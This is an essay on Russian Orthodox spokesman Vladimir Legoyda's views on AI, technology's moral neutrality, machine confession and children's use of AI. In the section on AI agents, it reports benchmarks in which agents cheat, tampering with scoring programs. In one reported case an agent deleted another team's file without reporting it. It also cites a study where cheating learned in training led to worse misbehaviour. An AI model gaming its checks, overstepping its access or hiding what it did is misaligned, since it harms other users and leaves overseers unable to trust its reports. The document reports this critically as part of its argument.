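# Vladimir Legoyda on artificial intelligence, the human person and the limits of technology

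## Who Legoyda is and what he has said about AI

Vladimir Romanovich Legoyda (born 8 August 1973) is a Russian journalist, university teacher and church official. He chairs the Russian Orthodox Church's department for relations with society and the media. Patriarch Kirill of Moscow has led the church, also known as the Moscow Patriarchate, since 2009.

Journalists who want to know what the Church thinks of artificial intelligence (AI) often ask Legoyda. His answers are few and short, but they touch on questions that philosophers and theologians debate at length: whether a tool can be good or bad in itself, which tasks people should keep for themselves, and whether a machine could ever be a person.

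### A layman in a church office

Legoyda's department is one of the Synodal departments, the central offices of the Church. They are named after the Holy Synod, which governs the Church between the larger Bishops' Councils. Archpriest Vsevolod Chaplin ran an earlier department for church and society from 2009 until December 2015. Legoyda was chairman of his department by 6 December 2016, when he moderated a round table at his university. *Церковь и внешняя политика России*, an account of that event, lists him as department chairman, professor and general director of a centre called "Church and International Relations". He was still chairman in November 2026.

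Legoyda teaches in the department of world literature and culture at MGIMO, the Moscow institute that trains many of Russia's diplomats. His degree is in political science. He also co-founded and edits *Foma*, an Orthodox magazine whose title is the Russian name of Thomas, the doubting apostle, and he has a Telegram channel. PIR Center's *Vladimir Legoyda*, an undated profile from a Moscow research institute on international security, also lists him as acting head of the Patriarch's press service.

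Legoyda is a layman, so he cannot hear confession or celebrate the liturgy, and his office gives him no power to define doctrine. In June 2025 he was the only member of the Supreme Church Council, which brings together the heads of the Church's departments under the Patriarch, with neither a clerical nor a monastic title. Bishops' Councils adopt the documents that commit the whole Church, and Legoyda explains them to reporters and officials. His department also runs a council of priests who blog, and it negotiates with the state on behalf of believers who write to the Patriarch with worries about new technology. His deputies, Aleksandr Shchipkov and Vakhtang Kipshidze, also express their own opinions in public.

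An exchange in 2023 showed the limits of Legoyda's job. When participants in a public discussion asked him what risks AI brings to society and to church life, he referred them to the answers Patriarch Kirill had already given at a church media festival. Legoyda's remarks on AI are good evidence of how a senior official of the Patriarchate reasons, but they do not settle what an Orthodox Christian must believe.

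### The remarks, in order of date

- 1 October 2016: a talk at the International School on Global Security, which became an essay in the journal *Security Index*. Legoyda (2016), in *Может ли технология быть безнравствнной, а религия стоять на пути развития науки?*, took up the two questions of his title, whether technology can be immoral and whether religion can stand in the way of science.
- 1 April 2021: a statement on digital identification, after new bills on the "digital transformation" of state services had alarmed part of the public. In the text that Orthodoxia News Agency's *В.Р. Легойда* (2021) reprints from the Patriarchate's site, he asked that the state use personal data only with informed consent and that citizens who refuse digital documents lose no rights.
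- 16 November 2023: a round table on AI at the state news agency TASS, part of a forum on AI ethics whose main organiser was a government centre for AI development. According to Orthodoxia News Agency's *В.Р. Легойда принял участие в круглом столе* (2023), again a reprint from the Patriarchate, he spoke about science, morality and the purpose of religion.
- June 2025: the St Petersburg International Economic Forum. Priest Tarasiy Borozenets, in OrthoChristian's *Orthodox Attitude Toward AI*, summarises his view there: AI is no global problem for the Church, only a particular case for the Christian philosophy of technology.
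- May 2026: a TASS interview that followed the launch of a joint project on the Sisters of Mercy, women who do charitable nursing and care. OrthoChristian's *There Are Areas Where Artificial Intelligence Should Not Be Allowed* gives it in English. He answered questions on religious content that AI generates and on children's use of AI.
- November 2026: a second TASS interview, chiefly about the Patriarch and the state of the Church. In the text that Radonezh's *В.Р. Легойда* (2026) reposts, he described the Patriarch's knowledge of AI and commented on people who hand all their work to it.
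- Undated: a comment on the radio station Mediametrics about automation, redundancies and the duty of an employer. SPZH's *The Church* relays it from *Foma*.

That is not much for ten years. The essay, the statement on identification and the radio comment do not mention AI by name; they are about technology in general, personal data and jobs. Two of the ten questions in the May 2026 interview were about AI. In November he judged how people use AI in one sentence, in reply to a playful question about which digital sins Dante would put in his hell.

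The wording is also not always his. The source for the 2023 round table is a press summary that quotes a few sentences directly. The source for the 2025 forum speech is a priest's two-sentence paraphrase, drawn from Legoyda's own magazine. The 2016 essay is the only sustained piece of reasoning, and it is based on a talk rather than a paper he wrote for print. Legoyda broadcasts and posts often, so he may well have made other brief remarks on AI. A longer treatment seems unlikely, because Borozenets's December 2025 survey of Orthodox opinion on AI cites only the forum speech for Legoyda.

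Legoyda has therefore never stated some of the conclusions that follow from his premises. For example, he has not published a definition of AI. In May 2026 he spoke of "what we call artificial intelligence" and added that people do not yet fully understand how much its spread has changed their lives.

### The Orthodox ideas he takes for granted

Legoyda speaks to audiences who have at least heard of the Church's teaching on what a human being is, which theologians call Orthodox anthropology. It starts from Genesis, where God makes man in his own image. Christians base human dignity on this. If the image of God gives people their worth, a person who is slow, ill or useless to an employer has as much worth as anyone else. Many of the Church Fathers, the early writers whom Orthodox theologians still cite as authorities, distinguished the image, which everyone has from the start, from the likeness,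 which a person grows into by living with God.

The word *person*, in Russian *lichnost*, has a stricter meaning here than in everyday speech. It means someone unique and free who is capable of relationship with God and with other people. Theologians developed the idea, including its emphasis on relationship, while debating the Trinity, the doctrine that God is three persons in one being. A person in this sense is more than a set of abilities, so a newborn who can neither reason nor speak is still a person. In *Artificial intelligence as a challenge for Christian Orthodox Ethos*, Panagiotopoulos includes freedom and relationality among the things that AI calls into question, and he warns that digital dependency and standardisation can make people lose their sense that the person is sacred.

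In Orthodox teaching, the soul is the life that God gives to a human being, and it belongs together with the body. In this teaching, death separates them and the resurrection will reunite them. Intelligence is only one of the soul's powers, so no increase in computing skill is by itself evidence of a soul. Freedom is the capacity to answer God or turn away from him, as well as to choose between options, and it makes people responsible for what they do. Borozenets lists consciousness, will and moral choice as properties that, in Christian theology, belong only to humans.

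In 2016 Legoyda retold the story of the Fall, translating it, as he put it, out of the symbolic language of the sacred book. Adam and Eve lived in a relationship with God, which broke catastrophically when Adam ate the forbidden fruit. Adam then hid, which means that fear had entered the relationship. He and Eve also became ashamed in front of each other and covered themselves. They could no longer survive in Paradise in that condition, so God, in Legoyda's reading, saved them by sending them out. Outside they needed tools, and Legoyda bases his whole attitude to technology on this. He also explains present cruelty by the Fall. When asked in May 2026 whether the world was going through a crisis of mercy, he replied that fallen human nature had never gone away.

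A sacrament is a rite, such as baptism, communion or confession, in which the Church holds that God himself acts. In confession, the penitent speaks to God in front of a priest, who stands as witness and then pronounces forgiveness. The priest may also give good advice, but that is not what makes confession a sacrament. Legoyda's strictness about confession will puzzle readers who think of it as a kind of counselling.

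Legoyda's view of religion's purpose explains why he says so little about AI. At the 2023 round table, Andrei Neznamov, who directed Sberbank's centre for AI regulation, asked how far religion wanted to shape the culture of using AI, and whether it could. Legoyda answered that religion's central concern is salvation, which does not come about by cultural means. He added that religion nonetheless determines culture in the end, because a culture cut off from its religious roots sooner or later reaches a dead end. On that view, the Church has no special programme for AI and judges it, like anything else, by its understanding of what people are for.

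### Who works on AI in the Church

Others in the Patriarchate have studied the subject more closely than Legoyda has. Much of the early work took place in the Inter-Council Presence, an advisory body that drafts documents for the Church's councils. In 2016 Legoyda said that it had been assigned a document on information and communication technology, and that participants worried less about religious dangers than that people might lose rights. On 17 February 2020 one of the Presence's commissions held a seminar on the challenges of AI, chaired by Metropolitan Clement of Kaluga and Borovsk and attended by clergy, publishing staff and writers (Orthodoxia News Agency, *В Издательском совете прошел семинар, посвященный искусственному интеллекту*, 2020). Four years later Clement still described the task as one of study. He told a conference that the Church should examine the problems AI will create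 for believers and raise them with the state (Orthodoxia News Agency, *Το Πατριαρχείο Μόσχας θα αναδείξει τα ζητήματα ηθικής*, 2024, citing TASS).

On 25 June 2025, Bishop Siluan of Peterhof, chairman of the Synodal Commission on Bioethics, reported to the Supreme Church Council on the challenges of AI. Patriarch Kirill opened the session with a speech on the same subject, which Orthodoxia News Agency's *Святейший Патриарх Кирилл возглавил очередное заседание Высшего Церковного Совета* (2025) prints in full. He said that the Church had never rejected scientific progress and that irrational fear of the future was foreign to its tradition. But he was worried that many people already prefer to talk to a machine and that some use one as their personal psychologist. He said that if people lose the habit of dealing with each other, they may lose the ability to love and forgive, and then the ability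 to tell good from evil, a loss he identified with the coming of the age of the Antichrist.

This seems at odds with Legoyda's remark, made in St Petersburg in the same month, that AI was not a global problem for the Church. The two men may have been answering different questions. According to Borozenets's summary, Legoyda was discussing AI as part of a theory of tools, while the Patriarch was describing how a habit affects the people who form it. Still, quoting only Legoyda makes the Patriarchate sound calmer about AI than the Patriarch did.

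The bioethics commission has since become the Synodal Commission on Bioethics and High Technologies. Its secretary, Archpriest Aleksandr Abramov, appears to be the A. A. Abramov of Sretensky Seminary who published *Религиозно-этические проблемы искусственного интеллекта*, an article on the ethics of AI and the Vatican's position. In it, Abramov (2020) suggested that a romantic period of inflated hopes and excessive fears was giving way to a more sober understanding. Borozenets reports that he has also pointed to a difficulty: the Fathers wrote nothing directly about such technology, so theologians have turned for help to Russian philosophers of technology of the early twentieth century. Priest Fyodor Lukyanov, chairman of the Patriarchal Commission on Family Issues, has proposed labels for content that neural networks produce, protection of minors from early access to AI, and a legal ban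 on giving machines a human image.

The commission's main partner outside the Church is Sberbank, Russia's largest bank and one of the country's leading AI developers. On 28 November 2026 Abramov met Aleksandr Vedyakhin, first deputy chairman of the bank's board, at Sberbank's annual AI conference. Radonezh's *Представители Сбербанка и Синодальной комиссии по биоэтике и высоким технологиям* (2026), a reprint of the commission's own account, reports Abramov as saying that the two sides already cooperate through a national commission and a jointly founded advisory council, both on AI ethics. Neznamov, who questioned Legoyda in 2023, attended for the bank. Legoyda is not listed among the participants. The talks covered AI's influence on people and the possibility of building technology that takes the Church's position into account, but the account lists no decisions. Sberbank sells AI and has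 its own reasons to want the Church's goodwill, and it is hard to tell from outside how much the advisory council influences its products.

In the November 2026 interview, Legoyda recalled a recent meeting at which Patriarch Kirill and Herman Gref, the head of Sberbank, talked at length about AI. He said Gref and Vedyakhin told church officials afterwards that the Patriarch's grasp of the finer points had surprised them, but he did not say which points they had discussed. Kommersant's *В РПЦ рассказали об интересе патриарха Кирилла к ИИ* (2026) repeated the story on 29 November, the day after Abramov and Vedyakhin met at the bank's conference, with Legoyda as its only source. Legoyda is a spokesman passing on guests' compliments to his superior, but his account does show that the Patriarch discusses AI with the people who build it.

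### No binding document

According to Borozenets, the Russian Orthodox Church had adopted no single document on AI by December 2025, and no council had ruled on it. In its account of its meeting with Sberbank a year later, the commission still treats the Church's approach to responsible use as something for experts to work out through discussion.

Several older Church texts touch on subjects close to AI. The *Basis of the Social Concept* (2000) contains the general principle that technology must serve people and must not infringe their freedom and dignity. In 2013 a Bishops' Council adopted a document on the processing of personal data, which Legoyda relied on in his 2021 statement. The closest to AI is a 2020 epistle of the Holy Synod, which Patriarch Kirill cited in a letter about a personal data bill to Vyacheslav Volodin, the speaker of the State Duma. Meduza's *Russian Patriarch Kirill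 urges State Duma to uphold fundamental right* (2022) reports that the Synod wanted public institutions, including the Church, to oversee digital identifiers, the collection of personal data and "automated decision-making". This demand concerns who should supervise such systems, and Legoyda has had no Church ruling to quote on what the systems are or what work people may give them.

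## Is technology morally neutral?

Legoyda has no ruling on AI to quote, so he relies on a general rule that a tool is neither good nor evil, and that the moral difference comes from the person who uses it. He set out this rule in his 2016 essay and applied it explicitly to AI in 2023.

### From the Fall to the knife

Legoyda starts from his reading of the Fall, in which people outside Paradise cannot survive without technology. He concludes that Christianity has the same attitude to every technology, whether a wheel, an aeroplane or a social network, and that this attitude does not change with time.

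Legoyda distinguishes between the use and abuse of technology, using a classic example from the Church Fathers. A knife can be used to cut bread or to kill a man. The knife itself is neither good nor evil, so the moral result depends on what its owner does with it. Legoyda calls this principle universal and writes that any technology is neutral and takes on a moral colouring only when someone applies it.

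If people cannot live without technology, as the story of the Fall suggests, then technology in general can hardly be sinful. It does not follow that every particular technology is harmless. Legoyda relies on the example of the knife for this stronger claim, but the knife is a favourable example because it has many innocent uses and does nothing until someone picks it up. A thumbscrew would be harder to defend, and so would nuclear weapons. The essay mentions nuclear weapons but asks only whether people may use them, not whether they may build them.

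The word "neutral" is also ambiguous. It can mean that a tool is never guilty of anything, as the knife example shows, that every tool has some good use, or that having a tool does not make people more inclined to one sort of act than another. The knife example does not help settle whether tools are neutral in this last sense.

### Anonymity and the paper passport

Legoyda gives considerable weight to people's inclinations when he discusses actual cases. He thinks the moral question about information technology arises mainly from virtual life, where an act does not fully take place and the person who does it can stay anonymous. He quotes Dostoevsky's story *The Dream of a Ridiculous Man*, whose narrator imagines that he once lived on the Moon or Mars, did something utterly shameful there, and then found himself on Earth, knowing he would never go back. The narrator wonders whether he would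 care when he looked up at the Moon. Legoyda credits the theologian Sergei Karuzin with the idea that Dostoevsky may have foreseen the internet, where people can act and hide their authorship from everyone without travelling to the Moon.

Legoyda identifies anonymity itself as the problem area. A defender of strict neutrality could reply that anonymity can be used well or badly, since whistleblowers need it as much as bullies do. But anonymity is a feature of the medium rather than one user's misdeed. If it weakens shame in millions of people at once, it affects what they do before any of them has decided anything.

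His other case is electronic identification. In 2016 he wrote that the Church does not mind why a citizen wants to keep a paper passport, as long as the state guarantees that those who refuse the electronic system lose no rights. He can therefore defend people whose fears he does not share. In the same essay he mentions Orthodox activists who talk of a "beast" computer in Brussels that could destroy all mankind.

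In the 2021 statement, Legoyda said that the Church does not consider digital technologies sinful by nature, but that worrying tendencies may accompany innovations that substantially change how the authorities deal with ordinary citizens. He complained that some services had become almost impossible to obtain except electronically. He also called it unacceptable for any organisation, whether state, commercial or non-commercial, to use digital technology for all-round control of human life. He quoted Patriarch Kirill's Christmas interview of that year, in which the Patriarch, speaking for himself, went further and said that digital tools could now provide total control over a person, including control of behaviour, and that nothing like it had been possible before.

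Officials and companies run the system, and the citizen can at best accept it or refuse. Legoyda therefore has to add to the rule about tools that people need protection from those who use tools on them. He finds this protection in informed consent and the right to refuse without penalty.

Both cases show that Legoyda takes freedom to include the power to refuse and the duty to answer for what one has done. If tools have no moral quality of their own, the whole responsibility falls on the person who chooses, which is fair only if that person had a choice. A citizen who can get a service only electronically has not really chosen to use it that way. Anonymity does a different kind of damage, because people can still choose but do not have to answer for their choices. The power to refuse and the duty to answer can conflict in practice, because the obvious remedy for online anonymity is to identify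 users, and identification is what alarms many of the believers who write to the Patriarch. Legoyda proposes no remedy in the essay, so he does not have to choose between the two.

In 2021 Legoyda was optimistic about the state. He said his talks with officials showed that it intended to protect people who preferred the traditional ways, but he named no bill or clause that would do so. In 2022 the Patriarch was still writing to the speaker of the State Duma about personal data.

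### Zizioulas's objection

Legoyda admits that some contemporary Orthodox theologians disagree with him. He names Metropolitan John Zizioulas, a Greek bishop and one of the most widely read Orthodox theologians of recent decades. According to Legoyda, Zizioulas holds that some modern discoveries in information technology are by nature unfit for anything good. Legoyda does not say which discoveries Zizioulas meant or why he objected to them, and the essay's notes cite no text by him. The next sentence is about the computer in Brussels, a pairing that is unfair to a serious theologian. Legoyda replies to both by repeating that, from the classical theological point of view, any technology is neutral.

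That restates the disagreement without settling it. Naming a good use for a suspect technology would refute Zizioulas, and with enough ingenuity this is usually possible. For example, cameras that track everyone in a city can also find a lost child. But a single good use does not answer a more modest version of the objection, that a technology with some good uses may still, by its design, make bad ones much easier or more tempting.

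Ecumenical Patriarch Bartholomew of Constantinople made a similar point in a speech in Istanbul in April 2018, which Nicolaidis and Costache (2026) quote at length in *Contemporary Orthodox Views of Information Technology and Artificial Intelligence in Online Resources*. Bartholomew praised technology for preventing disease and prolonging life, but he warned that the new means of communication steer people's desires and influence how they rank their values, as well as passing on information. This is a difficulty for Legoyda's rule, which puts all the moral weight on the moment of application. If Bartholomew is right, the tool may already have influenced what its user wants by then.

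Most of the official Orthodox statements in the survey are closer to Legoyda's view. They welcome research and warn against its misuse, and Nicolaidis and Costache complain that apocalyptic writers at best confuse technology with its misuse. Their survey covers English, Greek and Romanian material published before 2024, so it cannot show what Russian believers think. They also cite an interview in which Marius Dorobantu spoke of algorithms that "inherit our biases". This is a simpler problem for the neutrality rule than anything about desires. If a company trains a program on unfair hiring records, the program may sort applicants unfairly even when the employer using it intends to be fair.

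### More than instruments?

Legoyda voiced doubts of his own about whether technology is neutral in the radio comment on automation that SPZH relays. He gave the patristic view that no instrument is good or bad in itself, then asked whether technologies had reached a point where they could "hardly be called merely instruments". Fundamental changes were under way, he said, and their consequences were hard to foresee. Software now threatened office workers as well as manual labourers, and in five years society would look different. He said a responsible employer might have to either keep everyone on and lose business in the short term, or dismiss many people to save at least a few jobs. Theologians were discussing the matter too, he said, but so far had more questions than answers.

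Legoyda's own example of the employer doesn't fit easily under the rule about use and abuse. The software works as intended and the owner installs it to keep the firm in business, so there is no abuse in any ordinary sense, yet people lose their livelihoods. Calling this simply "use" leaves out that loss, which makes the decision hard.

SPZH gives no date for the broadcast, so the doubt Legoyda voiced there may be older than the essay rather than a later change of mind. He does not develop it in his dated remarks. At the round table of November 2023, he applied the plain rule to AI, saying that everything depends on how people use the scientific product, not on the product itself. He added that AI's effect on human beings was a philosophical matter that went beyond the technological results, which at least leaves room for the doubt. In the May 2026 interview that OrthoChristian published,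 he said of priests who blog that the problem is always how to do a thing, not whether to do it, though he had just ruled out confession to a machine under any arrangement.

### AI agents and the people who train them

Legoyda did not explain what would make a technology more than an instrument, but AI agents are a good candidate. An agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that takes a goal from its user and works through many steps alone, such as opening files, running commands and checking the results. A cook guides every cut of a knife, whereas an agent's user sets the goal and reviews the result, and what the agent does in between depends heavily on how the developer trained the model.

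In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that shows how much the choice of model matters. One of its benchmarks measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, which researchers call reward hacking. The score is the share of runs in which an agent cheats, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) explains that this cheating includes tampering with the program that scores the work, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. In one run, an agent assigned to free up space in a file store shared by several teams deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

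InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that, of the 20 models on the benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs. The highest rates were 50.9% for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The models faced the same scenarios, so users' intentions cannot explain the gap, and a tool that cheats in more than half of its runs is hard to call neutral.

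The user's instructions do affect how a model behaves. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) told 22 models not to cheat on cybersecurity exercises. Explicit prohibitions and the threat of automatic failure reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still cheated under the strictest wording, and four cheated more after a warning than without one. The UK's AI Security Institute also recorded models cheating in evaluations without being specifically prompted to. It treats its figures as a lower bound because its automated monitor may miss cases.

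Developers generally do not want their agents to cheat, but they rely on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching a desired result. If a shortcut earns the reward, training can reinforce it. InternetUA also mentions an Anthropic study from August 2026 in which models that had learned to cheat during training later behaved badly in more serious ways.

Legoyda could reply that developers are users too, although he has not made this argument himself. It would build on his remark at the 2023 round table that science in itself lies outside morality but acquires an ethical side once a researcher sets out to obtain or apply data. A company that trains a model is applying data, mathematics and computing power, and it can do this well or badly. Gray Swan's percentages would then reflect human decisions. The results for Google's models make this plausible. Gray Swan measured 8.0%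 for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen, both far below the figure for Gemini 3.8 Flash. A single developer can therefore produce agents that behave very differently, though the percentages do not show which decisions made the difference.

This reply keeps the responsibility with people, which is probably the part of the rule Legoyda would most want to keep. But he would have to give up the idea that a technology takes on a moral character only when it reaches the user. The developer's choices have already shaped the agent the customer receives, and the customer may be unable to tell how. "Abuse" is also a poor word for much of what goes wrong. A user who asks an agent to free up disk space is making a sensible request, and no developer trains an agent in order to destroy a neighbour's files. If anyone is at fault, the fault is carelessness, perhaps in releasing the agent without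 enough tests or in giving it access to other people's work. Orthodox prayers ask forgiveness for involuntary sins as well as voluntary ones, so the tradition allows for unintended faults. The knife example, in which a man either slices bread or commits murder, leaves out carelessness. Extending it to agents would require working out how much testing developers owe the public and how closely users must check the result, and Legoyda has not gone into either question.

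## What Legoyda would not hand over to machines

Legoyda came closest to listing which jobs people may give to AI in a TASS interview of May 2026, which www1.ru's *Neural networks will not replace a priest* summarised on 31 May. Asked about religious content made with AI, he began with a joke he had seen online. A voice asks a computer-generated priest which hymns nobody should sing at a funeral, and the priest answers, "Take me with you." Legoyda doubted that this counted as religious content. He then went through several kinds of church work and ruled out AI only for the sacraments, including confession.

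### Sermons

Legoyda said that a priest preparing a sermon may look for material with a search engine or even with AI, but should preach from the heart. He thought hardly anyone would dispute that. He had no objection to educational videos made with AI. He added that some seminaries and academies use AI, but only for teaching, so that students can feel the difference. He did not describe the exercise, but presumably students compare a generated sermon with one that a person wrote.

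Priest Aleksandr Volkov, who ran the Moscow diocese's information service, had taken the same position in November 2023. Dushakova and Dushakova (2024), in *Генеративный искусственный интеллект в российских православных сообществах*, quote him as saying that a sermon must be the pastor's personal word and that any priest can sense the falseness of a generated one. He, too, accepted the use of neural networks to find and sort information. Pope Leo XIV was stricter in February 2026, when he asked Catholic priests to stop using AI even to prepare sermons, according to Guzelbaeva (2026) in *Информационные технологии в сакральной практике*.

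Legoyda did not say who may write the sermon once the material has been found. A priest who has a program draft the text, then corrects it and delivers it with conviction, may still be speaking from the heart. Speaking from the heart cannot require that the words be his own, because Orthodox priests read out a homily at Easter attributed to John Chrysostom, who died in 407, and nobody thinks less of them for it.

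A 42-year-old Orthodox man whom Guzelbaeva interviewed in Kazan gave what seems a better reason. He said young priests are drawn to generating sermons too, but the themes should come from confessions and from talking with parishioners. A priest could describe his parish to a chatbot, but he may not repeat what he has heard in confession, which is often what he most needs to preach about.

Even using AI to find material has risks. An Orthodox woman of about 50 told Guzelbaeva that AI invents data and quotations from sacred texts. Speaking about the media in general, Legoyda said in an interview translated by OrthoChristian that readers now have to check facts that journalists used to check, and that people in church film sermons on their phones and share them. A priest who trusts an invented quotation from a Church Father may therefore mislead far more people than his own parishioners.

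### Why confession is different

Legoyda called talk of confessing to an electronic assistant "completely unacceptable". He gave no reason, and the interviewer did not ask for one. The explanation that follows comes from Orthodox teaching on confession, not from Legoyda.

God forgives the sins, and the priest is a witness who needs authority to pronounce that forgiveness. According to John's Gospel, Christ gave this authority to his apostles after the resurrection. Bishops pass it on by ordination. In the Russian rite, the priest tells the penitent that Christ is standing there unseen to receive the confession. At the end he lays his stole over the penitent's head, prays for Christ's forgiveness and pronounces absolution.

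A chatbot could give the advice that often goes with confession, perhaps better than a tired priest with a long queue. But it could not administer the sacrament, because no bishop has ordained it and, if it is not a person, it cannot stand before God as a witness to someone else's repentance. A better model would not change this, since forgiveness does not depend on the confessor's gifts, which is also why a dull or sinful priest can still give absolution. On this account, someone who confesses to a machine has not been to confession, however good the conversation was. This is why Legoyda can be relaxed about AI in other church work but rule it out completely here.

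Orthodox believers can accept that God hears people anywhere, and that a program might move someone to repent, and still deny that the conversation is a sacrament. Preparation for confession is a harder case. Many Russians prepare with printed booklets that list common sins, and a chatbot could go through the same list. Legoyda's rule for sermons suggests that this kind of help is harmless, but he excluded AI from "everything related to the sacraments and confession", which may rule it out. Secrecy is also a practical concern, because a priest is forbidden to reveal a confession, while a company may store what its users type.

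An art project in Lucerne, Switzerland, has already tried something like it. For three months from August 2024, visitors could talk with a digital Jesus. Guzelbaeva writes that it even took confessions, though the developers called it an experiment and not a replacement for real confession. Some critics called it blasphemy, but many participants described the conversation as a spiritual experience. An Orthodox priest can accept that they felt something, because a feeling doesn't make a conversation a sacrament.

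Legoyda's deputy, Vakhtang Kipshidze, made a broader argument in March 2023. Dushakova and Dushakova quote him as saying that nothing can replace contact between people, because they are made in the image of God and find joy, support and strength in each other. This is a reason to be wary of AI companions as well as AI confessors, but it could not by itself support a complete ban, since a person can talk to a chatbot and still have friends.

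### Children and bans

TASS also asked whether to ban or restrict AI for young children. Legoyda said that adults should certainly limit its use and not encourage it before a certain age, which he did not specify. He blamed parents' laziness for much of the problem, saying they hand a child a tablet to avoid doing something with him themselves. But he did not support alarmist statements about bans. He wanted to know whether anyone had studied the effects on the mind in depth, and suspected that in some areas the research was lacking. Meanwhile, he recommended the ancient Greek rule of moderation for adults as well as children.

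He took a similar view of films in November 2026, when TASS asked about a bill to fine online cinemas that show films discrediting traditional values. He said that some prohibitions were unavoidable but could not really change the situation on their own, and that good upbringing and education mattered much more. Others in the Church want more regulation. Kommersant reports that in October 2026 the Church proposed regulating AI-generated content jointly with the state.

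Legoyda was right to ask for research, because moderation is sensible advice but hard to apply without knowing what harm to look for. A half-hour limit would allow the same amount of time with a program that explains fractions as with one that does the homework.

### Purgatory and the Apocalypse

In November, TASS asked Legoyda about digital sins in Dante's hell. He said the question was very hard to answer quickly. In the text reposted by Radonezh, he then suggested that perhaps purgatory, rather than hell, would be needed for people who hand all their tasks to AI and do not want to use their own reason for anything.

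The Orthodox Church does not teach the Catholic doctrine of purgatory, so Legoyda was playing along with the question. His choice was still a mild one, because everyone in Dante's purgatory eventually reaches heaven. One of its terraces is for the slothful, whose fault most resembles the one Legoyda described. He also limited the charge to people who hand over everything because they would rather not think, which excludes someone who just asks a chatbot to tidy up a letter.

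Patriarch Kirill sounded much more alarmed on 26 November 2026, when he addressed the World Russian People's Council, a public forum that he heads, in Moscow's Cathedral of Christ the Saviour. He began by saying that many discoveries can help or harm people, a premise Legoyda shares. RT quotes him as saying that nuclear energy had already posed that dilemma and that AI was a far more powerful force. According to Vesti, he thought scientists had serious grounds for fearing a loss of control. He described a view that AI, armed with robots, might decide that people were an unnecessary link in the production chain. He said the fulfilment of the prophecies of the Apocalypse had never seemed so close.

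Kirill believes that people keep two advantages over AI, will and morality. He says these are the only areas where people can prove stronger than AI and keep it under their control, and that only faith in God gives them a chance of preserving both. The Moscow radio station Govorit Moskva also reports his explanation that a world of unrestrained consumption and pleasure reduces will and morality to nothing. Meduza's *Russian Orthodox Patriarch Kirill says God will task Christians with taming AI* (2026) summarises him as saying that God will give Christians the mission of taming the new force, and that Russia has a special part in it because its people combine scientific knowledge with deep faith. Some headlines went further than he did. Infox wrote that Christians must tame AI or there would be an apocalypse, but it quotes Kirill as saying only that the prophecies seemed close to fulfilment.

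Legoyda and Kirill worry about the same weakness. In Meduza's summary, Kirill complained that AI frees people from the need to think and take responsibility, which is very nearly what Legoyda would send people to purgatory for. But Legoyda describes lazy people as damaging themselves, while Kirill warned that a humanity without will or morals could lose control of its own future. The occasions explain some of this difference, since Legoyda was answering a playful question and Kirill was addressing a national assembly whose theme was "spiritual sovereignty". But even in May, when the subject was small children, Legoyda asked for studies instead of raising an alarm. Those remarks were not a rebuke to the Patriarch, because they concerned children's access to technology and came six months before his speech.

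Kirill's claim about faith is the weakest part of his argument. Many people without religion have strong wills and firm morals, and he does not explain in any of the reports why they could not keep AI under control. Faith also does not seem to stop people from turning to AI for guidance. In September 2026 Priest Valery Soskovets, who heads a parish in Kashira, near Moscow, told Vesti that people very often consult neural networks even on spiritual questions.

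### What Russian believers do with AI

Soskovets was speaking from experience, and there is little systematic evidence to compare with it. Dushakova and Dushakova searched a large Russian media database for 2023, the first full year after the release of ChatGPT, and collected 3,043 posts and articles in which a term for generative AI appeared within 25 words of a religious one. The search was loose enough to include some posts about a science-fiction heroine called Alisa, because Yandex's voice assistant has the same name.

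Most of the discussion was about the technology's limits and dangers. Believers had few doubts about using AI for practical purposes but became wary when it touched on religious meaning. They most often used it to make or edit pictures. In February 2023, the online community of Valaam Monastery posted nine generated images of the monastery, which received many likes and comments. One commenter elsewhere thought it dangerous to ask a neural network to draw Christ. The researchers found no generated religious texts on the religious sites, although a few individuals had shared a machine-written liturgy.

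This is close to the position Legoyda stated to TASS three years later. But posts show what people are willing to discuss in public, and someone who asks a chatbot about a private sin is unlikely to announce it. The researchers also note that they could study profiles but not the people behind them, and often could not tell which religious community a user belonged to. Chatbots have also changed a lot since 2023.

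In April 2026 Guzelbaeva interviewed one cleric and two worshippers from each of two Orthodox churches and two mosques in Kazan, 12 people in all, for 20 to 30 minutes each. Clergy and worshippers of both faiths agreed that a machine could not replace a priest or an imam. One of the two priests, aged 37, explained that in Christianity the spiritual bond passes from one person to another. The other, aged 50, thought an app that reminds people of prayers or feast days was a good thing, but wanted them to put the gadget down and help someone.

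A 22-year-old Orthodox woman was more relaxed. She said that if AI can find her a salad recipe, it can find an answer to her innermost question. She would read the options and think them over. She admitted that she seldom went to church and went to confession even less often.

Guzelbaeva concludes that young people are more willing than their elders to accept digital forms of religion. That may well be true, but six interviews with Orthodox believers are too few to establish it, and a Muslim woman of 24 took the strict view that using AI for sermons is dangerous. The woman of 22 may differ from the others because she rarely goes to church, not because she is young. Guzelbaeva says that people's involvement in religious life matters as well as their age. If involvement is the deciding factor, Legoyda's ban on machine confession will mostly reach people who would not have wanted it anyway.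 By her own account, the young woman also does not belong in Legoyda's purgatory, because she intends to think about the answers.

### Does relying on AI weaken thinking?

Kirill had already warned in a speech at the Kremlin in January 2026 that the unchecked spread of AI in schools could weaken pupils' natural intelligence, Orthodoxia News Agency reported. The best experiments support a narrower claim than his.

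*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. Some practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some with a version that gave hints designed by teachers, and some with only their books and notes. The ordinary chatbot raised practice marks by 48%, but in a later exam without it, the pupils who had used it did 17% worse than those who had used only books and notes. The version with hints raised practice marks by 127% and did no clear harm in the exam. These pupils were teenagers, so the results are weak evidence about the small children TASS had asked about.

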